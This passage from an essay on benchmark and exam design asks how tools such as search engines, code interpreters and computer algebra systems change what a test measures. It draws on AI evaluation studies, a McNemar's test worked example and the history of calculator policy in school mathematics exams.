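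The review ends with eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice on definitions is the most useful for deciding about tools. Designers should say what they are leaving out and measure each part of a multi-part ability separately. If people can't agree on a definition, it can help to say what the ability is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

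GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was designed to measure reasoning. Its designers gave their own model a calculator because arithmetic errors would get in the way. But other people could run the benchmark without one, and that difference would affect the scores. Bean and colleagues suggest asking the model for a mathematical expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the scoring program calculate the result. Every model would then get the same help with arithmetic, and nobody would have to decide whether to supply a calculator.

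Coding benchmarks have the same problem with definitions. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that the developers of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had used in their reports on those models. Only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, had an explicitly stated construct. For six others, one of the researchers inferred a construct from how the designers described their tasks. The researchers left out the ninth, FrontierSWE, because its introductory blog post contained too little information.

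The inferred constructs were broad, such as "software development capability" for SWE-bench Pro. Yet its tasks involve changing existing software to address a described problem, and automated tests check whether the changes work. Seven of the eight benchmarks reported a pass rate, the share of tasks on which a solution met the benchmark's criteria. Berndt and colleagues point out that a system with a high pass rate may still be unable to work out what a customer wants, design a large program or review someone else's code. They don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, and their preliminary study did not audit how each one was validated.

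Terminal-Bench appears to measure skill in using the terminal, the text window through which programmers give a computer commands, so removing the terminal would leave nothing to measure. SWE-bench Pro is less clear-cut because the answer depends on how its score is used. A developer who quotes the score as evidence about a model is treating the harness as equipment, while a company choosing between coding products would want the harness to count.

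### The same factual question, from memory and with search

The choice is easy to see with short factual questions, such as "In what year did this town open its first public library?" A model without search must have stored the date during training; otherwise it can only guess or decline to answer. The question therefore tests both stored knowledge and whether the model abstains when it lacks the answer, and a good benchmark reports these separately.

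OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has several thousand questions of this type, each with one short, undisputed answer. Each response counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers more specialised facts in fields such as law and health. It also includes what the firm calls a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

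Leading models differ widely on that rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) lists 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which the firm published in October, lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Accuracy alone would not show this. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first model answers 59% wrongly (about 24) and declines the other 16. The second answers only 4% wrongly (about 2) and declines 38. Both score 60%, but a reader who can't check the answers would be much safer with the second.

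With a search engine, the library question becomes a test of retrieval. The model has to write a useful query, find a reliable page, choose between sources that disagree and notice when none of them answers the question. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 38% on SimpleQA from memory, and that a version built for searching scored 90%. A SimpleQA score therefore means little unless readers know whether search was on.

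Memory still matters when search is available. A model with some stored information about the town can write a better query and is more likely to notice an impossible date. If the harness lets the model decide whether to search, it is unlikely to search when it doesn't detect a gap in its stored information. So the tendency to abstain, which AA-Omniscience measures without search, may also affect how well a model uses search. Perkins made a similar argument for keeping in the head whatever directs the tool.

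### Letting the purpose decide

Whether to use the memory score or the search score depends on what the score is for. Branford and Kraft (2026) make this point about mathematical ability in *The Benchmark Trap*. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thinking. Following earlier work by Wallach and colleagues, Branford and Kraft argue that designers should first replace the loose everyday concept with a precise definition for a stated purpose, then build the test and validate it against that definition.

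A scientist studying what a network has learned usually wants to measure the model alone. Search would mix the network's knowledge with the contents of the web, which change from week to week. The scientist may still allow a small aid, such as the calculator in GSM8K, to remove an unrelated obstacle.

A company choosing a product needs to know how the whole system performs on the company's own kind of work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a benchmark that Kamiwaza, an AI company with a commercial interest in the subject, built for such buyers. Models use tools to handle files, search documents and query databases. The benchmark has 19 question templates, each filled in 30 times with random values, and most models answered the resulting 570 items eight times. The repeats show whether a system gives dependable results, which a buyer may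 care about as much as its average score.

Some benchmark questions test whether a model can return an answer in a required format. In a test of reasoning, this requirement would add construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. But if a company's other software has to read the output, a correct answer in the wrong format is a failure, so formatting is part of the ability the test should measure.

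Someone estimating risk may need to measure yet another construct. If they are worried about deliberate misuse, they need to know what a determined person could get the model to do with good tools and many attempts. A test without tools, or an average over ordinary runs, could make the model look safer than it is. Bean and colleagues cite a study by Phuong and colleagues in which a model's best results came from responses it rarely produced, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one try. If they are instead worried that users will believe false answers, ordinary runs matter, including those in which search fails and the model falls back on memory.

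A designer can record these decisions in a short statement before writing any items:

> This benchmark measures how well [the model alone, or the model with named tools and limits] can [do what] across [which range of tasks], to help [whom] decide [what]. It does not measure [related abilities left out]. A score increase caused by [irrelevant help] should not count as higher ability.

For factual questions, two completed versions might look like this:

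| Part of the statement | Stored knowledge | Finding facts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A researcher compares what two networks have learned | A newspaper chooses an assistant for checking facts |
| Test-taker | The model alone | The model with a named search engine and a time limit |
| Ability | Recalls facts, and declines when it can't | Finds and reports facts, and declines when sources are inadequate |
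| Range | Stable facts in ten listed subjects | Facts of the kind the newspaper prints, including recent ones |
| Left out | Searching and judging sources | Recall without search |
| Irrelevant help | Training on the test questions | A web page that lists the test's answers |

The second row mostly determines the rules about which tools to allow. The last row is harder because a designer has to anticipate ways of scoring well that nobody has tried yet.

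### Where models stop resembling students

Exam bodies can leave much out of such a statement because they know their test-takers. Over 15,000 students sat Victoria's tool-free paper in 2007, enough to reveal small differences between groups on single questions. By comparison, Roig tested only 35 model configurations, which is a large number for a benchmark.

Those configurations were also closely related. Many came from one family, Qwen, and some were the same network with its reasoning mode switched on or off. Models built from the same network or similar training data may make the same mistakes, whereas students learn separately even when they share teachers and textbooks. Ten models failing an item can therefore be much weaker evidence about the item than ten students failing it, and statistical methods that treat test-takers as independent can give false confidence when applied to models.

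A model may also have trained on the test. Students practise on past papers, but an exam board can normally keep this year's paper secret until the day. Roig recounts an early check of GPT-4 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, using problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 and none of those posted later, which strongly suggests memorisation. Bean and colleagues note that even developers who act in good faith and never train on a popular benchmark's questions end up selecting methods that suit it when they keep trying to improve their results on it.

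Models can also fail where people would not. An examiner rarely asks one question in several wordings, since a student who can answer one version can normally answer the others, but language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. In the GSM-Symbolic experiments that Roig describes, changing only the numbers in a word problem noticeably altered the scores, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered them by up to 65%. Newer models may cope better, but a benchmark designer still can't assume that a model that answers one question correctly can answer similar ones. When setting out the range of tasks in the construct statement, the designer should specify whether the model has to succeed when somebody rewords the question, changes its numbers or adds an irrelevant detail.

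## Finding out which questions the tool changes

Most designers already have a stock of old questions. After writing a construct statement, they need to know which of those questions still measure what it describes when test-takers have the tool. Someone who knows both the subject and the tool can sort the questions by judgement. Test-takers can then answer them with and without the tool, which sometimes shows that the judgement was wrong.

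### Sorting by judgement

In *Exam questions when using CAS for school mathematics teaching*, the Slovene mathematics educator Vlasta Kokol-Voljc sorted traditional exam questions into five classes by what they would still test if students had a computer algebra system (CAS). She presented the scheme in 1999 and published it in a journal in 2000.

| Class | An item of this kind | What it still tests with a CAS |
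|---|---|---|
| CAS-insensitive | Explain why the prime factorisation of 10! contains one 7 but eight 2s | Almost everything it tested before |
| Changing with technology | Find the can that holds a given volume with the least sheet metal | Setting up the problem, since the calculus now takes seconds |
| Devalued | Compute the derivative of a complicated function at a given point | Operating the CAS |
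| Basic abilities and skills | Simplify an expression built from several algebraic fractions | Seeing the structure of the expression well enough to type it in |
| Rediscovered | Invent three word problems that all lead to the same quadratic equation | Creativity and flexibility, which teachers rarely tested because the answers are hard to mark |

Kokol-Voljc thinks the devalued questions were never good exam questions, because they reward rare calculation tricks, and that CAS only makes this obvious. But Artigue argues that techniques help students understand the mathematical objects they work on, which is a reason not to dismiss all of these questions so quickly.

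Small differences in wording can change a question's class. A student uses the same keystrokes to find the derivative of a function at a point and the slope of its graph there. Kokol-Voljc considers the slope question still worth asking, because the student has to know that the derivative gives the slope.

Kokol-Voljc also describes a scheme by Kutzler that classifies questions by how much of the work the CAS does and how well the student must know the software. Solving a system of linear equations takes only superficial knowledge of a CAS that has a command for it, but in-depth knowledge of one that doesn't. A question's class therefore depends on the software, and an update can change it.

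In 1996, Jones and McCrae proposed three simpler classes for the effect of a graphing calculator on a question. As Mueller and Forster (2000) summarise them, the tool has *no impact* if it contributes no more than a scientific calculator, it has an *impact* if it allows an alternative method, and it *trivialises* the question if the student needs little or no mathematics to use it. Mueller and Forster add that a tool can make a solution much simpler without trivialising the question.

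Lokar and Lokar, in *Slovene Final External Examination*, applied both sets of classes to a 12-question practice paper for the Matura, which Slovene students must pass to enter university. They worked through every question with DERIVE, a CAS of the time. These three questions show how Jones and McCrae's classes work in practice:

- **No impact.** An arithmetic sequence starts with 2, its nth term is 302, and its first n terms add up to 15,352. Find n and the difference between terms. The student has to know how such sequences work, and the remaining algebra is easy by hand (n is 101 and the difference is 3).
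- **Impact.** A rectangle with an area of 31.5 cm² consists of a square and a smaller rectangle whose shorter side is 2.5 cm. Find the sides of the large rectangle. The student has to write down x(x + 2.5) = 31.5 and reject the negative solution, but DERIVE can solve the equation. The official marking scheme gave a third of the marks for solving it.
- **Trivialised.** Find the zeros and stationary points of a given polynomial and draw its graph. DERIVE has a command for each part.

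Lokar and Lokar classed four of the 12 questions as trivialised, five as impact and two as no impact. The last question, about a bouncing ball, needed two labels because an ordinary calculator was enough for its first part, while DERIVE trivialised the second.

Working through the questions on the software revealed a problem that reading them might not have. One question asked for the value of an expression with fractional exponents, which should at least have tested whether students could enter it correctly. But DERIVE gave the right answer even if the student forgot the brackets around an exponent of −1/2.

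The labels are less certain than the counts suggest. Lokar and Lokar classed a question about rotating an ellipse as CAS-insensitive under Kokol-Voljc's scheme, but under Jones and McCrae's scheme they classed it as showing an impact. They also warn that the meaning of the categories depends on who applies them, so it would make sense for two people to sort the items separately and discuss the ones they disagree on.

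Carlsen (2019), in *What algebraic knowledge may not be learned with CAS*, wanted to know exactly which mathematics the software removes. The two earlier studies she names, Flynn and McCrae (2001) and Kokol-Voljc, both concluded that CAS devalues the mathematics in traditional exercises to some extent, but neither identified precisely what was lost. Carlsen took the algebra exercises from ten years of final exams for ninth-grade students in the Faroe Islands and solved each by hand, noting every elementary step that involved a letter. She then solved them with GeoGebra, a popular mathematics program, and recorded the commands.

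For example, to find where the lines y = x + 4 and y = −½x + 1 meet, a student working by hand sets the expressions equal, collects the terms in x, moves the constants, multiplies both sides by a fraction and substitutes the result back. In GeoGebra, the student enters the two equations, highlights them and presses "Solve". Another exercise asks which of seven numbers satisfy 4x − 2 < 2. By hand, a student can substitute each number in turn, but in GeoGebra it is quicker to solve the inequality. Comparing the two lists of steps shows a designer which skills an item no longer tests when students use the tool. Carlsen concluded from her own solutions, without measuring students' learning, that students who always use a computer algebra system for such exercises may not learn some fundamental algebraic structures.

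### Trying the questions on students

*Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations* (Morgan and Stevens, 1991) tested designers' judgement with nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools. Advanced Placement (AP) exams are American exams that can earn high-school students university credit. One section of the trial exams had 40 items that should not have required a calculator, and only about half of the students could use one there. The items in the other section required a calculator, and everyone could use one.

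Calculators substantially improved performance on 3 of the 40 items, so the designers were right about the other 37, at least as far as large effects go. This is a good record, but designers relying on judgement alone would have left those three items in a section meant to be fair to students without calculators.

The 40 items also had higher *internal consistency reliability* among students without calculators. This statistic is high when students who do well on some items tend to do well on the rest. Perhaps calculators made scores depend more on things that had little to do with calculus, such as how good a student's machine was. Students whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives scored higher in both sections than students with scientific calculators. However, stronger students may have been more likely to own an advanced calculator, so we can't tell how much of their lead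 came from the machine.

Morgan and Stevens also checked for differential item functioning between male and female students. Relative to the 40 items that didn't require a calculator, the items that did were harder for female students than for male students of similar ability. Allowing calculators on the 40 items substantially changed this gap on only one of them. Most of the problem therefore seems to have come from the new type of item rather than from permission to use a calculator, so an audit of the old items would not have found it.

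Testing companies also have reason to measure these effects because their records of how many people answer each item correctly may be wrong once test-takers have a calculator. Brent Bridgeman studied the GRE, which graduate schools use, after studying the SAT, the American university admissions test, in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell, 1995). *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions* (Bridgeman, Cline and Levin, 2008) concluded that most items needed no adjustment. For items likely to show an effect, adding about four points to the percentage of correct answers would be enough. If 60% of people had answered such an item correctly without a calculator, about 64% could be expected to do so with one. Bridgeman and colleagues also expected little or no effect on gender and ethnic differences.

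A standard adjustment like this helps predict total scores, because errors on individual items partly cancel out. It is less useful for deciding whether to keep a particular item, since the calculator may change one item by ten points and another by none.

To find out what a calculator contributes, the tester has to decide who gets one. *Calculator Use on the GRE revised General Test Quantitative Reasoning Measure* (Attali, 2014) compared people with the same score on that part of the test. On most questions, especially the easier ones, those who used the on-screen calculator were more likely to be right than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the calculator helped, because test-takers chose when to use it. Those who used it may have already understood the question and been checking their arithmetic, and those who didn't may have been guessing.

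### Running a model both ways

Evaluators can give an AI model the same test twice, so they don't need the two separate groups that Morgan and Stevens needed. A *matched no-tool control* is a run of the same model on the same items under the same instructions, with only the tool removed.

Without a control, a correct answer after a tool call does not show that the tool helped. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, where an agent had to say what material a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote and ran code before answering correctly, but the code only displayed the original photograph again. A model with no tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

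Guo and colleagues tested two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that can write code to manipulate images and do calculations. The tests covered photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics problems. Each agent ran once with its tools and once under a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a separate model on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, but without examples of tool calls.

At least one of the two tool-free set-ups solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. These figures somewhat favor the tool-free side because it had two chances at each problem, one of them with a different model.

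Comparing each agent's results with and without tools avoids this difficulty. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.3% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The average effect was close to zero, even though almost a fifth of DeepEyesV2's results changed. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since a model can give different answers on two identical runs.

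The average effect of tools varied between benchmarks. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without. On the mathematics benchmark WeMath, it scored 37.8% with tools and 43.1% without. Tools did sometimes help these agents, but a record of tool calls was a poor guide to when.

A scientific simulator had a much larger effect in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026). PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of water, for example to predict whether minerals will clog a geothermal well. Each of the benchmark's 200 questions has four options, and the correct one depends on a quantity that PHREEQC computes. Within 24 steps, a model has to write an input file, run the program, find the relevant figure in the output and record the letter of its answer.

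Without the simulator, six models scored between 27.0% and 42.0% when they answered directly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to reason at length before answering, still without the simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 140 times as much text and gained 6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each lost 4. This second control is useful because a tool also lets a model work at greater length, and here the extra length alone helped little.

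With the simulator, five of the models gained between 15.0 and 41.5 points over the better of their two tool-free scores. Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 42.0% to 83.5%. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell by 17.0 points, from 40.5% to 23.5%. The harness gave it a table of contents for the simulator's output, and it had to request the parts it wanted. It ran out of steps and left 150 of the 200 questions unanswered. It answered 47 of the other 50 correctly, although these may have been the easier ones. When the harness instead put up to 100,000 characters of output directly into the text the model read, the model's score rose to 47.0%, above both of its tool-free scores. Because the simulator was the same in both cases, the loss came from the interface.

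The five models that gained overall also missed some questions they had answered correctly without the simulator. GPT-5.4 gained 110 items and lost 19. Zhang and colleagues treat such losses as a sign of instability, but they are hard to interpret on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by chance. Without the simulator, GPT-5.4 answered only 54 of the 200 questions correctly, when guessing would give about 50, and it chose option B 109 times. Most of the 19 answers it lost were probably correct by chance.

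*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions in ten subjects that they should be able to answer from memory, and offered them a related tool that could not answer the questions. For instance, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models each answered 500 questions. They got 98.2% right without a tool and 63.5% right when the unnecessary tool was available. Guessing can't explain this drop, because the models' scores were nearly perfect without the tool.

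The models often failed without calling the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, but called the tool on only 7.8% of questions. It correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0% and called the tool on 76.0% of questions, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its losses. The tool had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B or Grok 4.1 Fast.

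Paturi and colleagues then added an instruction explaining that tools were optional and did not limit which questions the model could answer. Flash-Lite's score rose from 23.4% to 64.4%, and Llama's from 38.0% to 83.6%. But the instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B call the tool less often on questions that needed it, down from 94.4% to 72.4%. These are older models, so current ones may lose less, and each model answered every question only once per condition. Still, the experiment shows that offering a tool can change a model's score even if the model never uses it.

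These three studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest, because they used very different questions. Paturi and colleagues chose questions that models could already answer, so an extra tool could barely improve their scores. On PHREEQC-MCQ-200, the models scored close to chance without the simulator and needed numbers they could not work out in text, so the simulator could improve their scores much more. Guo and colleagues' agents could already solve many of the image problems by looking at the original picture. The models also differed in how well they could use their tools, and some harnesses made the tools harder to use than others did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a tool will have the same effect on their own benchmark as it had on somebody else's.

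It is hard to remove the tool without changing anything else. If the instructions still tell the model to search when it has no search engine, the control may measure confusion. If the tool run allows 24 steps and the control allows one short reply, the extra steps may explain part of the gain. One way to separate these effects is to add a run in which the model can call the tool but gets nothing back. Guo and colleagues did something similar by deleting the tools' results from finished transcripts and asking for a new final answer. DeepEyesV2's answers stayed right or stayed wrong on 83% to 94% of problems, depending on the type of problem, so the tools' results rarely determined whether it answered correctly.

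### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a designer runs one model on 200 mathematics items, once with a code interpreter and once without. The results below are invented.

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | 112 | 38 | 150 |
| Wrong with the tool | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The score rises from 60% to 75%, a net gain of 30 items, with 38 gains and 8 losses. Both scores would be the same if the model had gained 30 items and lost none, or gained 75 and lost 45. A designer would want to know about those 45 losses but couldn't detect them from the overall scores.

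*McNemar's test* estimates whether the difference between two such runs could be due to chance. It ignores the 154 items with the same result both times, because they don't favour either condition. If the tool made no difference overall, each of the other 46 items would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so we would expect about 23 of each. The test statistic is the square of the difference between gains and losses, divided by their sum:

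(38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 900 / 46 ≈ 19.6

If the tool made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20, 10.83 about one time in 1,000, and 19.6 about one time in 100,000. With 75 gains and 45 losses, the net gain would be the same, but the statistic would be 900 / 120 = 7.5, which is much weaker evidence that the tool made a difference.

An ordinary test for comparing two percentages treats the runs as if they used different items. Here it gives a statistic of only about 10.3, because it doesn't account for some items being hard in both conditions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise advises comparing two systems item by item, which leaves less uncertainty about the difference.

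McNemar's test assumes the questions are independent. The 200 questions in PHREEQC-MCQ-200 come from only 21 scenarios, so a model that misunderstands one scenario may fail several questions at once. In such cases, the designer should also check whether the gain appears across most scenarios or comes from a few.

The test also doesn't identify which items the tool changed. If the model solves an item 80% of the time with or without the tool, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it succeeds with the tool and fails without it, and the same chance of the opposite result. Fifty such items would produce about eight apparent gains and eight apparent losses, so all eight losses in the example could be luck, as could some of the 38 gains. Before moving or dropping any items, the designer should run them several more times in each condition and compare the model's success rates.

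Suppose the designer wants a tool-free section and a tool-assumed section, like the two papers in Victoria. Once the repeated runs have confirmed which group each item belongs to, the decisions might look like this:

| Result | What to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | Whether a single command answers the item | Keep it in either section, or only in the tool-free section if one command is enough |
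| Right only with the tool | What the tool contributed | Move it to the tool-assumed section if the tool did only supporting work; leave it out of that section if the tool did everything |
| Right only without the tool | Why the tool run failed | Keep the item and fix any fault in the harness; drop it if the item itself is faulty |
| Wrong both ways | Whether the item is solvable and the answer key correct | Keep it if it is sound; otherwise correct or drop it |

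The runs alone don't justify keeping an item in the tool-assumed section, even if it is one of the 112 that the model solved both ways, which look the safest. A strong model can find the maximum of a cubic with or without a CAS, so its result stays the same even though the item tests much less when the CAS is available. The runs show only changes in difficulty, so the designer still needs the sort by judgement to find changes in what an item measures.

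For the 38 gains, the transcripts show what the tool did. On one item, the model without the tool might have found the right counting argument but made a mistake multiplying two long numbers. If the construct is reasoning, the arithmetic was an irrelevant obstacle, and the item belongs in the tool-assumed section. On another, the model with the tool might have copied an integral into a single command and reported the output. That item tests almost nothing when the tool is available, so the designer should rewrite it or leave it out of the tool-assumed section. It can stay in the tool-free section if integration without software is part of the construct.

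Deleting the eight losses would raise the with-tools score and could hide a real fault. If the model ran out of steps, as Gemini did with PHREEQC, or refused because it misunderstood what the tool was for, users may have the same problem. A benchmark of the whole system should count such failures until the developer fixes the harness, though a benchmark of the model alone can disregard them.

The 42 items that the model got wrong both with and without the tool provide no information about the tool yet. Some may have wrong answer keys, but the sound ones are worth keeping because a better model may solve them, perhaps only with the tool.

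The designer should repeat the audit with several models. Zhang and colleagues found that the items models lost with the simulator only partly overlapped between models. If only one model loses an item, the cause is probably how that model uses the tool. If every model loses it, the designer should look for a fault in the item or the harness.

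## Setting the rule for tool use

An audit shows a designer which questions change when test-takers have a tool. The designer then has to decide what test-takers may use, preferably before writing many new questions, because an exam in which everyone has a computer algebra system (CAS) needs different questions from one in which nobody does. An exam is hardest to write when half the candidates have a CAS.

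### Ban, permit, assume, supply or split

In 2009 Paul Drijvers compared national final examinations in Western Europe and identified four policies on technology (summarised in Trouche, Drijvers and colleagues, 2013, *Technology-Driven Developments and Policy Implications for Mathematics Education*). Some examinations forbid technology in all or part of the paper. Some allow it but set questions on which it gives no advantage. Some recommend it and set questions where it is useful, but don't reward students for using it. The rest require it and reward its use.

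These policies differed less in practice than in wording. Drijvers found that many countries that recommended or required technology still concentrated on pencil-and-paper skills. They either barred technology from part of the examination or worded questions to require a written method.

Drijvers's scheme groups a complete ban with an examination that has one tool-free part, although the two have very different effects. It also doesn't separate examinations where students bring their own tools from those where everyone gets the same one. The table below makes both distinctions.

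| Rule | Validity | Fairness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the tool | Measures unaided ability, but leaves out work that needs the tool | Equal conditions, if someone can enforce the ban | Cheap to run, though questions need numbers that work out by hand |
| Permit it | Mixes ability with access to the tool, unless the tool gives no advantage | Favours owners wherever the tool helps | Examiners must check every question for neutrality |
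| Assume everyone has it | Allows harder and more realistic questions, but can miss skills the tool takes over | Depends on who can afford the tool and who has learned to use it well | Families or schools buy the tool, and examiners replace old questions |
| Supply the same tool to all | As above, without differences between tools | Removes differences in ownership but not in practice | The examining body provides and maintains the tool |
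| Split the test | Gives separate evidence about work with and without the tool | Depends on the rule in each part | Two sets of questions, and some topics taught in two ways |

Permitting a tool without requiring it gives examiners the most trouble, though it looks like the mildest rule. If some students have the tool and others don't, every question on which it helps is unfair, and examiners can't always spot these questions in advance. In the Advanced Placement (AP) calculus trial that Morgan and Stevens ran, calculators substantially helped on three of the 40 questions that should not have needed one. A paper on which the tool gave no advantage would also not test whether students use it well. Kissane, McConney and Ho (2015) point out in *Review of the use of technology in Mathematics education* that testing whether students know when to use a CAS takes some questions on which it helps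 and some on which it doesn't.

If examiners assume that every student has the tool, they solve that problem, but every student must then have one. Kissane and colleagues, who wrote their review for the school curriculum authority of Western Australia, found that a CAS calculator cost 10% to 20% more than a graphing calculator from the same manufacturer. Adjusted for inflation, it cost no more than scientific and graphing calculators had when they first entered the state's examinations. In a survey of 367 teachers, about 80% of those in Catholic and independent schools saw no equity problem with CAS, while teachers in government schools were more evenly divided. Few teachers from poorer areas replied, so the survey probably understates the equity problem.

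Besides price, some teachers saw differences in teachers' expertise and training as a significant threat to fairness. Some in less well-resourced schools warned that if the examination stopped requiring the technology, their students would have less access to it. Requiring a tool can therefore be fairer than permitting it, because schools then have a reason to buy it and teach everyone to use it.

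Naming one device removes differences between brands, but not differences in students' skill at using it. The rules of the European Schools (2017) refer to a single calculator, the TI-Nspire CX CAS, which students must put into a restricted examination mode called "Press-to-Test". Schools keep spare calculators in the examination room, already in that mode and with the same language setting. The rules still list setting the mode among the things students must master.

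Relying on one device can also narrow a course. In *Use of Technology in Secondary Mathematics*, a report for the International Baccalaureate (IB), Drijvers, Monaghan and colleagues thought the IB had perhaps overemphasized the graphing calculator. They also compared the IB's rules with those of six countries, all of which permitted graphing calculators in at least some exam papers. Some also permitted CAS. The countries differed on whether students had to clear the calculator's memory and whether questions should expect students to use technology or merely allow it.

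But none of them allowed the internet. Trouche and colleagues mention experimental examinations in Denmark as an exception to the usual limits on communication. An examiner can predict fairly well what a calculator will do with a question, but a student who is online can ask another person or find a worked answer. A search engine poses the same risk in an AI benchmark, which is why Anthropic blocked websites that discussed Humanity's Last Exam when it ran that test.

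### How Victoria arrived at two papers

Victoria has used almost all of these rules in turn. Its examiners permitted graphing calculators in the calculus subjects in 1997, and from 1998 they assumed that students had them. In 1997 they took care not to give an advantage to students who already had one. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey describe that year as a transition that gave teachers time to learn what the calculators did, schools time to buy them, and a second-hand market time to develop.

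The examiners ruled out the same approach for CAS because it would have affected the questions far more. A graphing calculator helps with only some questions in a calculus paper, so examiners can set papers that give its users no advantage for a year. A CAS carries out much of the algebra and calculus in the course, so a paper that gave its users no advantage would have had to leave out much of what students had learned.

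Results from the first CAS examinations, held in November 2002, show how large the advantage could be. Evans, Norton and Leigh-Lancaster, in *The Victorian Curriculum and Assessment Authority (VCAA) Mathematical Methods (CAS) Pilot Study*, compared the 78 pilot students with students on the ordinary course, who answered some of the same questions with graphing calculators. One question asked for the derivative of 15 + e^(0.04t) sin(πt/3). Students working by hand need the product and chain rules and can easily drop a term. The CAS group averaged 1.75 marks out of 2, and the other group averaged 1.07. On a graph-sketching question, where both kinds of calculator offer similar help, the CAS group averaged 1.61 out of 3 and the other group 1.53.

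The pilot students came from three volunteer schools, so they may have been stronger to begin with. But the gap was much wider on the derivative than on the graph, as one would expect if the CAS was responsible. Under a "permit" rule, students with and without CAS would have competed on the derivative question for the same university places.

Instead, the state gave the CAS students their own course, accredited in February 2001, and their own examinations, which shared about 75% of their questions with the ordinary ones. Each of the three schools used a different brand of calculator. In March 2001 the state's tertiary admissions body confirmed that every university had accepted the new course as a prerequisite. It also agreed to scale the results in the same way as those of the ordinary course for the first two years. Without these promises, students would have taken a risk by volunteering.

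In 2003 the pilot grew to just over 250 final-year students in 11 schools. From 2006 the CAS course ran in parallel with the ordinary one, and by 2009 about half of the students were taking it. Examiners assumed students had CAS in the two calculus subjects from 2010 and in the elementary subject from 2011. The elementary subject contains little algebra, but many students take it alongside a calculus subject, and the authority did not want them to need two calculators.

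According to Drijvers and colleagues, a pilot allows time to train teachers and develop materials, but for some years the system has to prepare two groups of students for further study. Waiting would have been less disruptive in the short term but risked underestimating how fast the technology would change. In Victoria, moving from the first pilot classes to a common rule took about nine years.

Before 2006, students could use technology in both examination papers. Some teachers and universities worried that CAS students might not learn enough algebra by hand, although Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey say there was no convincing evidence of this. From 2006, students sat a one-hour paper worth 40 marks without technology, then a two-hour paper worth 80 marks for which examiners assumed they had the designated technology. Most teachers the authority consulted supported the change. A large minority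 wanted to keep technology in both papers, and very few wanted to remove it altogether.

The examinations count for 66% of a student's final score in the subject, and work done in school counts for the rest. The tool-free paper is therefore worth about 22% of the final score and the tool-assumed paper about 44%. The tool-free paper carries enough weight to give students a reason to practise by hand, while the greater weight of the tool-assumed paper shows them that most mathematical work outside school involves software.

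The split also let examiners ask about the same topic in two ways. In one tool-free question from 2021, a sample of 25 light globes lasted 250 weeks on average, with a population standard deviation of 10 weeks. Students are told that a standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95, and must find an approximate confidence interval for the mean lifetime. They divide 10 by the square root of 25 to get 2, then go 1.96 × 2 weeks either side of 250, which gives roughly 246 to 254 weeks. The arithmetic is easy, so the question tests whether students understand the procedure. One of the teachers Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey consulted said that in the other exam paper, students could get the interval quickly from the calculator and move on to "something more interesting".

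She added that examiners can also test understanding of a procedure in a tool-assumed paper by asking students to show that a given result holds, but said these questions take a lot of time. Another of the four teachers thought that using technology in both papers would work equally well if teachers had enough support. The other three strongly supported keeping the tool-free paper.

While the two courses ran side by side, the shared tool-free paper also gave evidence that CAS students had kept their by-hand skills. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey think universities and the public might not have trusted the reform without the split.

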